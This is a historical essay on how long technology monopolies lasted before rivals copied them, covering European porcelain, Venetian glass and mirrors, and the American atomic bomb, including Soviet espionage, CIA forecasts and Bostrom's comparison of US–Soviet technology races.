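A few pieces of Chinese porcelain reached Europe in the Middle Ages, but regular supply began only after Portuguese ships arrived in China in the 1510s. Between about 1575 and 1587, workshops in Florence under Grand Duke Francesco de' Medici made the first close European imitation. This was soft-paste porcelain, a mixture of white clay and the ingredients of glass that fires at a lower temperature than the Chinese kind. It was white and somewhat translucent, but pieces often warped or cracked, and production faded after Francesco died. McCray (1996), in *The Culture and Technology of Glass in Renaissance Venice*, mentions the porcelain alongside the glasshouses that the Medici family ran with hired experts. Soft paste was a substitute made from different materials, and too little of it was made to hurt the trade in Chinese porcelain.

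More than a century later, two men in Saxony tackled the problem by systematic experiment. The mathematician Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus had used large lenses and mirrors to focus sunlight on minerals, and had learned how they behaved at temperatures an ordinary kiln could not reach. Johann Friedrich Böttger was a young alchemist who had boasted that he could make gold, and Augustus the Strong, the ruler of Saxony and king of Poland, had detained him to make him prove it. When no gold appeared, Böttger went to work with Tschirnhaus on porcelain, which Augustus collected at great expense.

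The two men varied the clay, the heat and the flux, the ingredient that makes the mixture melt. According to the history published by Meissen, the factory that grew out of their work, Böttger first produced a hard stoneware. The last step was to replace its clay with white kaolin, and the first successful firing of true porcelain was on 15 January 1708. Tea Masters (2022), a tea blog, gives 9 October 1708. The earlier date may refer to test pieces and the later one to a finished vessel. Augustus founded the factory on 23 January 1710, and production began that June in the Albrechtsburg, a castle above the town of Meissen.

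Böttger's early porcelain used alabaster, a soft calcium mineral, as its flux, which set it apart from the Chinese recipe. The factory changed to feldspar only later. Of the four things a copier may lack, the Saxons got only the knowledge that such a material was possible from China. They worked out the rest themselves, comparing their results with samples of real porcelain.

### The letters of Père d'Entrecolles

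While Meissen was starting production, the French Jesuit missionary François-Xavier d'Entrecolles was learning the Chinese method in Jingdezhen, the center of the Chinese porcelain industry, where he often visited converts. In *The First Letter from Père d'Entrecolles*, dated 1 September 1712, he explained that these visits had let him study the manufacture, and that he thought a detailed description would be of some use in Europe. He wrote a second letter in 1722. He also mailed home a sample of kaolin, according to Tea Masters.

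The letters covered nearly the whole process. *殷弘緒書簡所見陶瓷樣式及相關問題*, a study by 余佩瑾 (Yu Pei-chin) of the letters and the wares they describe, lists among their topics the sources and preparation of the raw materials, the recipes and application of the glazes, the firing and opening of the kilns, and the potters' worship of a kiln god. Some of the information came from craftsmen. One convert who had made porcelain told d'Entrecolles the proportions he used for a newer kind, based on a third mineral. But d'Entrecolles was not a potter, and he probably reversed the proportions of kaolin and petuntse.

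D'Entrecolles's letters came too late to help with the first European copy. Böttger had succeeded four years before the first letter was written, and it was not printed until 1717. The letters were more useful to everyone else, because Meissen kept its recipe secret but anyone who read French could study them. Yu notes that Meissen was still the only European kiln making hard porcelain when the first letter was published, and that the letter's publication set off discussion and experiments. According to a catalogue entry for the British Library's copy of d'Entrecolles, the letters were fundamental to the establishment of Sèvres, the French royal porcelain factory.

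Sèvres made only soft paste until about 1770. French makers had had a published description of the Chinese method for half a century, but they knew of no good French source of kaolin, the clay it required, until prospectors found one near Limoges in the late 1760s.

### Meissen's short monopoly

Augustus guarded porcelain more closely than any Chinese emperor is known to have done. He kept Böttger in custody until 1714 and put the works inside a castle. According to Rau Antiques, a dealer, few workers knew anything about the process, and most of those knew only part of it. Only a handful of men, called arcanists, knew the complete secret, or arcanum. Byzantium may have protected Greek fire in the same way. The weakness of dividing knowledge this way at Meissen was that rivals knew exactly which men to approach.

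Claudius Du Paquier, an official in Vienna, approached two Meissen workers. Christoph Conrad Hunger, an enameler and gilder, left for Vienna in 1717. He claimed to know the arcanum, the secret method for making porcelain, but could not make any. Samuel Stölzel, who had been in charge of the kilns, followed in early 1719. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *German and Austrian Porcelain in the Eighteenth Century* reports that, with his help, the new factory could make hard-paste porcelain by about 1719. Du Paquier needed Stölzel because the rest of the method was of little use without someone who could judge a firing.

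Rau Antiques attributes Stölzel's flight to a scandal over an illegitimate child, a feud with a colleague and a large offer of money. A dealer's account is weak evidence for his motives, but all three are plausible. He soon wrecked his work in Vienna and returned to Meissen, which took him back for his expertise. The sabotage set Vienna back but did not restore the monopoly, because other people in Vienna had by then watched him work.

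Sturm-Bednarczyk and O'Donovan (2005), in *The Early Viennese Porcelain of Claudius Innocentius du Paquier*, argue that Vienna did not steal Meissen's recipe, since the Viennese paste was chemically different. This is a good reason to doubt that Stölzel handed over a formula that Vienna then used unchanged, but it does not show that he contributed little. A kiln master also knew how to build and fire the kiln and how to recognize a bad batch, which would have helped even with a different paste.

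The copiers then taught others, and Meissen could not control this second round of copying, just as China could not control the silkworms that left Khotan. Hunger went to Venice and helped start another factory there in about 1720. The larger wave came in the German lands in the 1740s and 1750s, and several of the new works relied on Joseph Jakob Ringler, who had learned the process in Vienna. A map in *German Porcelain of the Eighteenth Century* (1990) marks Höchst, Fürstenberg, Frankenthal, Ludwigsburg, Nymphenburg and Berlin among the centers of the industry.

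The table counts each lead in white porcelain from about 600 for China and from 1708 for Meissen.

| Leader and copier | Total lead | Years after regular contact began |
|---|---|---|
| China and Korea | 300 to 400 years | 300 to 400 years |
| China and Japan | About 1,000 years | Up to 1,000 years |
| China and Europe | About 1,100 years | About 200 years |
| Meissen and Vienna | About 11 years | About 11 years |

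Distance explains about 900 of the years Europe took to copy Chinese porcelain. For the remaining 200, Europeans could buy porcelain but had no practical way to hire a potter from Jingdezhen, and for much of that time few made a sustained effort to copy it. By contrast, Vienna was only about 400 kilometers from Meissen, and Du Paquier could make an offer to a man who spoke his language. Japan is the most informative case in the table because it had centuries of nearby trade but produced no copy until skilled potters arrived.

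### Murano and the secret of clear glass

Venice had been trying to keep skilled workers at home for four centuries before Meissen opened. Its glassblowers had a guild by 1271, and in 1291 the government ordered all glass furnaces to move to Murano, an island about 1.5 kilometers north of the city. The historian Francesca Trivellato, writing in Epstein and Prak's *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* (2008), attributes the move to the risk of fire, though popular accounts often describe the island as a kind of prison for glassmakers.

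The move may have made the workers easier to watch, but it also put all the furnaces along one street, where glassmakers struggled to keep secrets from their neighbors. Families included recipe books in their daughters' dowries, and recipes sometimes disappeared from one furnace and turned up at another, so the whole island shared the secret that mattered to the state.

The guild also wanted to keep that secret from foreigners. According to Viva Interiors, a glass firm, the Murano masters asked the government in 1295 to banish forever any master who taught the craft abroad. Banishment mattered even to a master who had already left, because it cut him off from his family and the guild, and many glassmakers who went abroad meant to come back. *Vetrai muranesi in Fiandra e in Inghilterra nel Cinquecento* describes the early departures as short trips to nearby places, often during the weeks when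 the furnaces closed each year. McCray points out that this closure, which the guild enforced partly to limit output, also gave workers a convenient time to leave.

In the fifteenth century Murano gained a much more valuable technique to protect when its glassmakers began producing cristallo, an almost colorless glass. Ordinary glass has a green or yellowish tint from impurities in the sand and ash. To make cristallo, glassmakers ground quartz pebbles from the Ticino and Adige rivers into a powder that was up to 98 percent silica. They burned seashore plants, mostly from Syria and Egypt, then dissolved the ash, filtered it and boiled it down to nearly pure sodium carbonate, which made the silica melt at a workable temperature. They added a little manganese to cancel the remaining tint.

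Trivellato cites newer evidence that the Murano master Angelo Barovier, traditionally credited with inventing cristallo in about 1450, perfected a technique from earlier in the century. Within a few decades most Murano producers knew it. Outsiders wanted it too because cristallo was expensive. McCray calculates from inventories of the 1450s that a cristallo vessel cost more than a hundred times as much as a common tumbler.

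Venice restricted workers and materials. In 1482 the Council of Ten, the committee responsible for the republic's security, approved a rule barring foreigners from working cristallo. It relaxed the rule in 1490, when masters were scarce, but only for foreigners who had practiced on Murano for fifteen years and had a house and family there. The government also tried to stop the resale of Levantine ash to other glassmaking towns. Rivals had to smuggle it or use inferior ash from beech wood or wine dregs.

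### Glass in the Venetian manner

Foreign rulers got around these rules by offering Murano masters more money. In 1569 a master named Bortolo di Alvise asked Cosimo de' Medici for 200 ducats a year and another 50 in advance. The Barovier workshop had paid a master 100 ducats a year in 1460, though prices had risen by 1569. McCray estimates that by the early seventeenth century the Medici were paying their regular glass masters at least three times what a skilled builder earned in Florence.

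In 1592 Lorenzo Usimbardi, the Medici grand duke's secretary in Venice, reported home on the quantity, quality and price of Murano's glass, because the grand duke wanted to revive the family's furnaces in Pisa. Usimbardi put Murano's sales at about 182,000 ducats. McCray compares this with roughly 2.2 million ducats for Venetian woolen cloth in the same year and concludes that the republic protected glass partly for prestige.

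When Archduke Ferdinand of Austria set up a private glasshouse at Innsbruck in 1563, the Venetian government let Murano masters work there, apparently in breach of its own rules. Such glass was therefore certainly being made abroad by 1563, a little over a century after Barovier. But Ferdinand's glasshouse would have failed Wilkins's test, since it probably could not have continued if the Venetians had gone home.

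More durable industries developed farther north. According to *Vetrai muranesi in Fiandra e in Inghilterra nel Cinquecento*, Flanders and England made good glass in the Venetian manner (*à la façon de Venise*) during the sixteenth century, though experts can apparently still tell it from Venetian imports. A record of 1597 mentions two Italian glassblowers in Amsterdam, where Jan Soop's glasshouse later employed some eighty families, both Italian and local.

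Excavated glass shows that Dutch copies came close to Venetian originals. One rubbish dump in Amsterdam, which archaeologists date to between 1592 and 1610, held more than 50,000 pieces of glass. McCray examined over two dozen samples from Dutch digs and analyzed their chemistry. The clear glass contained soda from plant ash, as Venetian glass did, and its material and workmanship were about as good as average Venetian work. It matched Murano's common glass and its second-best clear glass, but no sample matched cristallo. The Dutch makers may have lacked the purified ash or the ability to make it. Cristallo also decays in wet ground, so any they made may have vanished.

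Murano's lead in clear glass, counted from about 1450, lasted roughly a century until the first good copies and about 150 years until Amsterdam had an industry of comparable quality. If only true cristallo counts, the lead was longer, though by how much is unknown.

Printed accounts appeared even later in the spread of Venetian glassmaking than in the spread of porcelain. Antonio Neri, a Florentine priest who had experimented in Medici glasshouses and worked in Antwerp, published *L'Arte Vetraria*, the first printed book devoted to glassmaking, in 1612. It attracted little notice until Christopher Merrett translated it into English in 1662 and the German glassmaker Johann Kunckel published a German edition in 1679. By then, northern Europeans had been making Venetian-style glass for about a century.

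The book could not have created that industry by itself, because readers had to know the craft already. It contains no instructions for building a furnace, and Neri leaves several steps to the judgment of the *conciatore*, the specialist who prepared the glass mixture. It was very useful to trained glassmakers who wanted to try new mixtures, and historians give it some credit for the English and Bohemian inventions of the 1670s.

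### Colbert's mirror makers

Mirrors were a separate monopoly that began later. Venetian craftsmen blew glass into a cylinder, opened it and worked it into a flat rectangle, which other workers polished and silvered. The mirror makers had their own guild from 1570, and the number of masters rose from 356 in 1595 to 809 in 1672. Large mirrors were very expensive, and French buyers were sending large sums to Venice for them. Jean-Baptiste Colbert, the finance minister of Louis XIV, decided to have them made in France.

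In June 1665 his agent, Marco Bormioli, was looking for recruits on Murano. Three glassmakers had helped beat up a priest and were afraid of arrest. Zecchin, in *Le avventure dei vetrai muranesi emigrati in Francia*, identifies them as Antonio Cimegotto, Giovanni Civran and Gerolamo Barbini, and reports that they accepted Bormioli's offer. From August about ten Murano workers were in France. They did not want to teach the French their craft, but they gave away its secrets when drunk.

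The Venetians stayed for almost three years. After one of them died, the frightened survivors agreed to go home in return for a pardon, their travel costs and permission to open a workshop with money from the mirror makers' guild. Venice kept the first two promises but not the third. The three men started a business without the funds and could not keep it going. In 1670 they tried to return to France, but Colbert turned them down. He may have found them too much trouble, and he seems to have no longer needed them.

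*Guerra degli specchi*, a page by the glass seller Veve Glass, dates the first Venetian-style mirror made in France to the year after the workers arrived, which would be 1666. This fits Trivellato, who places Colbert's recruitment of the workers and the founding of the royal mirror works in 1665–66. By then, Venice had led in large mirrors for at least 96 years, counting from the founding of the guild, and somewhat longer counting from the first mirrors. Colbert had a copy about a year after recruiting the workers. As with Justinian's silk, a long monopoly ended quickly once a ruler set out to acquire the technology.

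### Were there assassins?

The best-known story about Murano is that Venice sent killers after glassmakers who fled. Veve Glass claims, without citing a document, that the Venetian ambassador in France ordered the murder of Antonio della Rivetta, the leader of Colbert's recruits, and that Venice tried poison after the attempt failed. Della Rivetta was probably the same man as Zecchin's Antonio Cimegotto, who survived, returned home and regretted going back. Zecchin's summary mentions the death that frightened the others but does not call it a murder. A poisoning is possible, but workers in a foreign city also died of ordinary illnesses, and their friends had reason to suspect murder.

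The evidence for a later case is much better. In 1754 the State Inquisitors, a small tribunal that dealt with threats to the republic, learned that a porter named Pietro de Vettor had fled from the house of the glassmaker Daniele Miotti with a copy of his master's recipes. Fearing that he would take them to Bohemia, they ordered his death. *Una condanna a morte di dubbia utilità* (Zecchin, 2024) documents the order but does not say whether anyone carried it out.

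Zecchin then asks what the Bohemians could have learned from the stolen recipes. He compares a surviving older copy of the Miotti family's recipe book with Kunckel's German edition of Neri, which Bohemian glassmakers probably knew, and finds that much of the material overlaps. The most serious loss would have been the recipe for aventurine, a brown glass full of glittering copper crystals, which Kunckel had heard of but could not make. The comparison assumes that the recipe book had not changed much in nearly a century. If that is right, the Inquisitors were willing to kill a man mainly to protect the recipe for a decorative glass, many decades after Venice had lost its lead in clear glass and mirrors.

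The Venetian government was therefore prepared to order a killing at least once. Neither Zecchin's case nor the French affair proves that it ever succeeded, and one order from 1754 is poor evidence for a policy in the 1500s. Trivellato observes that the penalties often failed to stop people from leaving. The Council of Ten took up the problem of departing workers in 1547 and again in 1597, which suggests that its first measures had not worked. Museo Correr, one of the city's civic museums, describes emigration as growing after the sixteenth century despite strict laws.

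Venice had more success where it could act openly. In 1587 the head of the glassmakers' guild asked the Council of Ten to have competing furnaces in Treviso, Padua and Vicenza destroyed. All three towns were under Venetian rule, and the owners complied. Beyond its borders the republic mostly had to bargain, as it did with the mirror makers. From 1660 the guild's merchant-producers had to pay unemployed masters an annual subsidy, which gave the masters one less reason to look for work abroad.

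Venice had also benefited from migrant workers. Zecchin notes that Murano's glassmakers learned to make a transparent red glass from a young man from Lorraine at the end of the fifteenth century. The silk weavers who fled Lucca after 1314 brought Venice a major industry, and the city had little interest in punishing them for leaving home. Kunckel had learned to make ruby glass with gold, but a disloyal assistant stole the method. Kunckel wrote that he gave it up once everybody was making it, content to have taken the first and best of the profits.

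### Cast plates and lead glass

The French soon stopped relying on the Venetian method. In 1688 they patented a process in which workers poured molten glass onto a large flat surface, let it cool and polished it. Cast plates could be larger than those made from blown cylinders, up to the limits of the casting surface and the furnace. The process also halved production time and replaced skilled blowers with unskilled workers. After 23 years, the tacit knowledge Colbert had worked hard to import mattered much less.

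Murano's glassblowers did not adopt casting until the mid-nineteenth century. They persuaded the government to ban foreign mirrors, including the large French ones that nobody in Venice could make. Trivellato attributes this resistance at least partly to economics. A casting works needed far more capital than any Murano furnace, and its mirrors would have had to compete with established French ones. Small mirrors and beads needed little capital and sold well.

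Competitors to cristallo, Venice's clear glass, appeared at almost the same time. English furnaces had burned coal, which gave more heat, since the government banned them from using wood in 1615. In 1676 an English patent covered a clear lead glass that was heavy and sparkled when cut. That same year, according to Trivellato, Kunckel made a clear glass in Bohemia with potash, an alkali from wood ash, instead of soda. Both competed with cristallo in quality and cost less, and neither depended on the Levantine plant ash that Venice had tried hard to control. By then cristallo had led the market for about 225 years, counting from about 1450, although good imitations had existed for more than half of that time.

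The Venetian ambassador in London, Alberti, reported in the 1670s that thick, white English drinking glasses surpassed those of Venice. In 1674 he wrote that the Murano workers there had no work and were starving or leaving.

Murano survived by making goods other than crystal glassware. Its furnaces used about 572 tons of soda ash a year in 1592 and nearly 1,200 tons a year in the 1760s. But of the 1,670 tons the guild bought in 1780, only 190 went into crystal glassware. Most of the rest went into beads, windowpanes and small mirrors, and merchants shipped the beads to West Africa and North America. By the early eighteenth century, some Murano glassmakers had begun to copy Bohemian potash glass for their finer pieces.

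## The atomic bomb and its successors in declassified records

The United States guarded the atomic bomb much more closely than Venice did its glass. The army gathered the bomb's designers at Los Alamos, an isolated laboratory in New Mexico, censored their letters, and did not tell most of the project's workers what they were making. The American monopoly still lasted only about four years. Governments have since declassified many papers from the period, so historians can compare what officials in Washington believed about the American lead with what Soviet engineers were doing.

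### Forty-nine months

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union exploded its own on 29 August 1949, just over 49 months later. The Soviet bomb released about as much energy as 22,000 tons of TNT. According to Lynceans, a science website, it may have been very similar to the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki.

American officials learned of the first Soviet nuclear test from radioactivity in the air. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* explains that an interim network for detecting such tests was not operating routinely until the spring of 1949. On 9 September the director of the CIA told President Harry Truman about abnormal contamination over the North Pacific, and Burr notes that the director's first explanation was an atomic explosion in Asia. If the Soviets had tested a bomb a year or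 two earlier, American leaders might not have known that their monopoly had ended.

Other countries took longer than the Soviet Union. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, about 7, 15 and 19 years after the United States. Eleven years after the Soviet Union ended the American monopoly, the United States still had a much larger arsenal. Brow reports that in 1960 it had 3,127 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union had 354.

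### Six races between the same two rivals

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, compares the race for the atomic bomb with five others between the United States and the Soviet Union, including one for multiple warheads, which let a single missile hit several targets. He concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important technology projects. But he warns in a note that the gaps are somewhat arbitrary, because they depend on what counts as an equivalent capability. The table shows how much some of the gaps change under another reasonable definition.

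| Race | Leader in the book | Gap in the book | Gap under another definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States | 49 months | |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States | 36 months | 9 months, to the Soviet test of August 1953 |
| Satellite | Soviet Union | 4 months | |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month | 10 months, to the first American in orbit |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 months | Soviet lead of about 15 months, by first full-range flight |
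| Multiple warheads | United States | 60 months | About 60 months, by first flight tests |

Which country had intercontinental missiles first depends on the definition. Bostrom counts deployed systems, and the United States deployed Atlas in the autumn of 1959, a few months before the Soviet R-7 entered service. But the R-7 had flown an intercontinental distance in August 1957, and Atlas did not until November 1958.

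The hydrogen bomb is harder to date than the other five technologies. It gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, and uses an ordinary atomic bomb to start the reaction. The United States first tested one in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, and *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, published by the Wilson Center, quotes CIA historians who stressed that this was only nine months after the American test. But Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the 1953 device got most of its power from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. The Soviet Union first tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Bostrom's table gives the Soviet date as 1953, but his gap of 36 months fits only the later test.

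Even the 36-month figure may overstate the American lead in usable weapons. The device the United States tested in 1952 weighed about 80 tons and used refrigerated liquid fuel, so no bomber could have carried it. The Soviet Union dropped its 1955 bomb from an aircraft. The United States first tested a hydrogen bomb by airdrop in May 1956, although it had been stockpiling air-droppable ones since 1954.

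These choices affect the typical gap. The median of Bostrom's six gaps is 20 months, but changing only the hydrogen bomb's gap from 36 months to 9 cuts the median to 6.5 months.

The list also covers only races in which two great powers badly wanted the same technology and were both already working on it. The gaps show how far apart such rivals finish, but they are a poor guide to how long a monopoly lasts when the rival has not started. Countries with fewer resources or less interest took far longer. China put a person into space in 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union. Britain's date for long-range missiles, 1968, marks its purchase of American Polaris missiles rather than the development of its own.

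Bostrom adds a case in which the second inventors did not know they were behind. By the early 1970s, British government cryptographers had discovered the two main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, but they kept the work secret. Academic researchers published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978, without help from spies. Secrecy gave the British a few years' lead in a field where rivals needed no factories or rare materials.

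### What people expected at the time

Some of the people closest to the science expected the American atomic monopoly to be short. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, told the secretary of war that any country with good technical and scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. In June 1945 a committee of scientists under the physicist James Franck warned that the Russians could repeat the work within a few years, even if the United States tried to hide it.

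General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected the American monopoly on the atomic bomb to last at least twenty years. As late as 1948, according to Brow, he wrote that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry, technical skill and number of scientists to come close to the American achievement.

The CIA's forecasts fell between these two. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), published in the agency's own journal, traces them. In October 1946, CIA analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted one could appear before 1953. In July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and they repeated this on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. British intelligence predicted January 1951, 16 months too late. Steury observes that the CIA's forecasts became less accurate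 as they became more precise.

The analysts relied most heavily on evidence about uranium, the raw material of the bomb. Prewar geological surveys showed little good ore in the Soviet Union, and the analysts trusted those surveys over newer evidence from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany. In January 1947 an informant reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. The main use for so much pure calcium was extracting uranium metal from ore, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of metal a month. Wartime aerial photographs supported the informant's figures, and shipping papers later showed the calcium going to a uranium plant near Moscow.

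CIA analysts concluded that this much calcium pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium, the other material that can fuel an atomic bomb. They reasoned that the Soviets did not have enough uranium for such reactors, so the program must be going badly. Yet by the analysts' own figures, the Soviets already had 514 tons of uranium oxide, which would contain roughly 440 tons of uranium. Ord estimates that the American plutonium program used about 500 tonnes and produced several bombs. Even on the CIA's numbers, a shortage of uranium was a weak reason to expect no Soviet bomb until 1953.

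The analysts also based their timetable on the American project. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had at best a small test reactor, like the one the United States had first run in December 1942. At the American pace, a bomb could follow no earlier than January 1950, which they called the absolute lower limit. The Soviets beat that date by four months. The timetable left out the advantages of coming second, such as published information, stolen documents, captured German scientists and the certainty that the bomb would work.

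Accurate news of Soviet difficulties may have made the forecasts worse. The CIA's 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* reported that in the summer of 1947 the highest Soviet authority, presumably Stalin, had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress. The report may well have been true, but a program can be behind its own schedule and still be well ahead of outsiders' expectations.

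Groves instead made the mistake of judging the Soviet Union by its ordinary industry and, in Brow's view, did not understand how much Stalin would spend. Soon after Hiroshima, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet program, received orders to build a bomb as fast as possible, regardless of cost.

American intelligence did somewhat better with the hydrogen bomb. The CIA's *NIE 65*, written before the Soviet test of August 1953, found no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing such weapons, although it was. But it also said that the Soviets might test fusion reactions by mid-1953 and were very unlikely to manage a full-scale device soon. That forecast was fairly good if only the Soviet test of 1955 counts as a hydrogen bomb, but it was another failure if the 1953 test counts too.

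### How the Soviet Union caught up

Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* describes a study by Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish of the RAND Corporation, a research organization working for the US Air Force. The study, based mostly on Russian scientific journals, found that Soviet atomic work began at about the same time as American work and continued through most of the war. Many Americans had thought the Soviets started work on the bomb only in 1945, which made their success look astonishingly fast. But the Soviets' early start had limited value. Ord notes that the program lost its priority when Germany invaded in 1941, and that in 1943 it had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

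The Soviets' first advantage over the Americans was knowing that a bomb could work. Ord compares the decision to build one to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers. A government might spend a fortune and get nothing, so most hesitated to spend much. Evidence that the bomb was feasible removed that risk. The Soviet Union expanded its program in 1942, after its spies reported that other countries were working on a bomb, and expanded it much more after Hiroshima. American secrecy was also a clue, because Soviet scientists guessed why the names of leading American physicists and chemists had disappeared from scientific journals.

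The United States then published much of its own work in the Smyth Report, which Groves had commissioned and which came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The report explained how to separate the useful form of uranium from the rest, build a reactor and make plutonium. It left out implosion, the method of squeezing a plutonium core with carefully shaped explosives. Groves knew that his scientists would soon disperse and talk. He hoped that publishing what he could not protect would make clear what was still secret and make it easier to prosecute anyone who revealed it.

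The report mainly confirmed what Soviet spies had already told Moscow, but it did give the Soviets one unexpected clue. The first edition contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products build up inside a reactor and can stop it from running. The Americans deleted the sentence from the next edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line, noticed the deletion, and realized that the problem was important.

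Soviet spies supplied most of the stolen detail. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official, passed on a summary of British research at about the time American scientists received it. In March 1943 the Soviets learned, probably from the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium and would produce plutonium for a bomb. This pointed them to a cheaper route. A uranium bomb needs a form of the element that makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium, and separating it out took about 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget. Plutonium is much easier to extract because it is a different element and can be separated chemically.

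Fuchs later moved to Los Alamos with a group of British scientists, and in October 1945 he gave the Soviets a very detailed description of the implosion bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at the laboratory, had described the design a year earlier, and David Greenglass, a machinist, passed on information about the shaped explosives. Soviet intelligence collected perhaps 10,000 pages. Its recruiters rarely offered the physicists money, because appeals to the good of the world worked better. Unlike Meissen's porcelain workers, who had left for pay and personal reasons, the scientists gave secrets to a country that was then an American ally.

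From these cases, Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programs between two months and two years after each breakthrough. The Soviets still needed nearly four years after Fuchs's detailed report to explode a bomb. The Americans, who had to invent the design, exploded theirs slightly less than three years after Groves took charge.

### Uranium and industry

Much of the delay came from the need for materials. During the war Groves had set out to corner the world's uranium through the Combined Development Trust, a joint American and British body that bought up foreign supplies. According to Ord, the two countries controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war. Steury writes that their ore was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. The United States and its allies also restricted exports of equipment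 that the Soviets might use to process uranium ore.

The Soviets eased their uranium shortage in several ways. At the end of the war they seized German uranium, which Kurchatov said let them start their first plutonium reactor about a year sooner. They brought German specialists to the Soviet Union to make uranium metal. By 1946 they were also mining deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence did not know about. Most of all, they put huge numbers of people to work on poor ore. The CIA's *NIE 11-3A-54* estimated that by the end of 1953 East Germany alone had yielded enough ore for 10,000 to 15,000 tons of uranium metal. The satellite countries' ore probably averaged between 0.03 and 0.3 percent uranium oxide, and the estimate concluded that only a vast amount of hand sorting could explain the output.

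By the early 1950s the CIA had accepted that Soviet uranium reserves could support a large program. Groves's attempt to corner uranium had failed because the element is common in low-grade rock. Control of the best ore made the Soviet bomb more expensive and probably delayed it somewhat, but it could not stop a government willing to dig up and sort huge amounts of poor ore.

Britain's experience shows that knowledge alone was not enough to build a bomb quickly. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, so Britain knew how the bomb worked without needing spies, yet it tested its own three years after the Soviet Union. The United States had ended most nuclear cooperation in 1946, and the British government decided to build a bomb only in January 1947, then took almost six years. The Soviets began an all-out effort in August 1945 and took four years, although the war had done far more damage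 to their country. They were probably faster mainly because of how much labor and money Stalin was prepared to commit.

### How much time the spies saved

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviets usually range from one to two years. Ord attributes the two-year figure to the historian Richard Rhodes, who based it mainly on plutonium. Without spies, the Soviets would have learned of the plutonium route from the Smyth Report in August 1945 instead of in March 1943.

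That is a difference of 29 months, but the Soviets could not use all of it. In 1943 they had few scientists on the project and very little uranium, so an idea that arrived then might have sped up the planning more than the bomb itself. How much time the spies saved depends on whether design was the main obstacle. If the program was mostly waiting for uranium and plutonium, a stolen blueprint saved less time, because the engineers could have worked out a design while the mines and reactors were being built. Kurchatov estimated that the captured German uranium saved about a year, which equals the lower estimate for all the spying.

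In September 1951, two years after testing their copy of the American bomb, the Soviets tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design. This suggests that they could have built a bomb without the American blueprint by about then, though they had also learned a good deal from building the copy.

Without espionage, the Soviet test would have come between about August 1950 and August 1951, and the monopoly would have lasted five or six years. The British had forecast a test in January 1951, which falls inside that range. The CIA's most probable date, mid-1953, would still have been about two to three years late. Spying therefore accounts for a quarter to a half of the CIA's error, and the rest came from misjudging Soviet uranium, industry and determination.

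### What the monopoly bought

Brow credits the American monopoly on the bomb with offsetting the much larger Soviet army in Europe, which let the United States send soldiers home and return factories to civilian work. Brow also credits it with giving American leaders the confidence to stay involved in Europe.

But the United States could not use the monopoly to make the Soviet Union give way on the issues that mattered most to it. During those four years, Stalin tightened his control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control through the Baruch Plan of 1946. According to a study that Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the Soviets rejected the plan because they saw it as a way to lock in American dominance.

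Soviet behavior may have changed once the monopoly ended. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) follows the historian Marc Trachtenberg in arguing that Stalin was careful not to provoke the United States into war before he had the bomb, and became bolder afterward. Its best example is his support for North Korea's invasion of South Korea in June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet test. The timing fits, but Stalin had other reasons to expect the invasion to succeed, including the Communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from South Korea.

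### Could the United States have used its lead?

Some people in Washington wanted to destroy the Soviet program before it could succeed. Truman wrote a private note in June 1946 about building up a stock of atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. He never acted on it, and historians disagree about whether an attack could have worked.

In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that a four-year nuclear lead would amount to a decisive strategic advantage, and that any other technology would require a much longer lead. He estimated that during the war, atomic bombs cost about as much as conventional explosives of the same power. Including development costs, they were roughly as expensive as firebombing for each person killed. By 1950, when the stockpile had passed 100, they were about ten times cheaper. A country with a four-year lead could therefore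 develop far better weapons than its rival had. Christiano guessed that two years would be too short, and he invited correction from people who knew the history better.

Critics replied that the early arsenal was too small and too weak. Most of the bombs yielded about 20 kilotons, and slow propeller bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet fighters. By official counts released much later, the United States had 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948.

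The *Harmon Report* of 12 May 1949, an American military study of the planned atomic attack on the Soviet Union, strongly supports this objection. It predicted up to 2.7 million deaths, severe damage to oil refining and a loss of 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity, but said the industrial loss would not be permanent. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book led by Katja Grace, one participant pointed out that the Soviet Union had already recovered from a comparable blow, the loss of much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The participant also thought an atomic attack would simply have prompted Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe.

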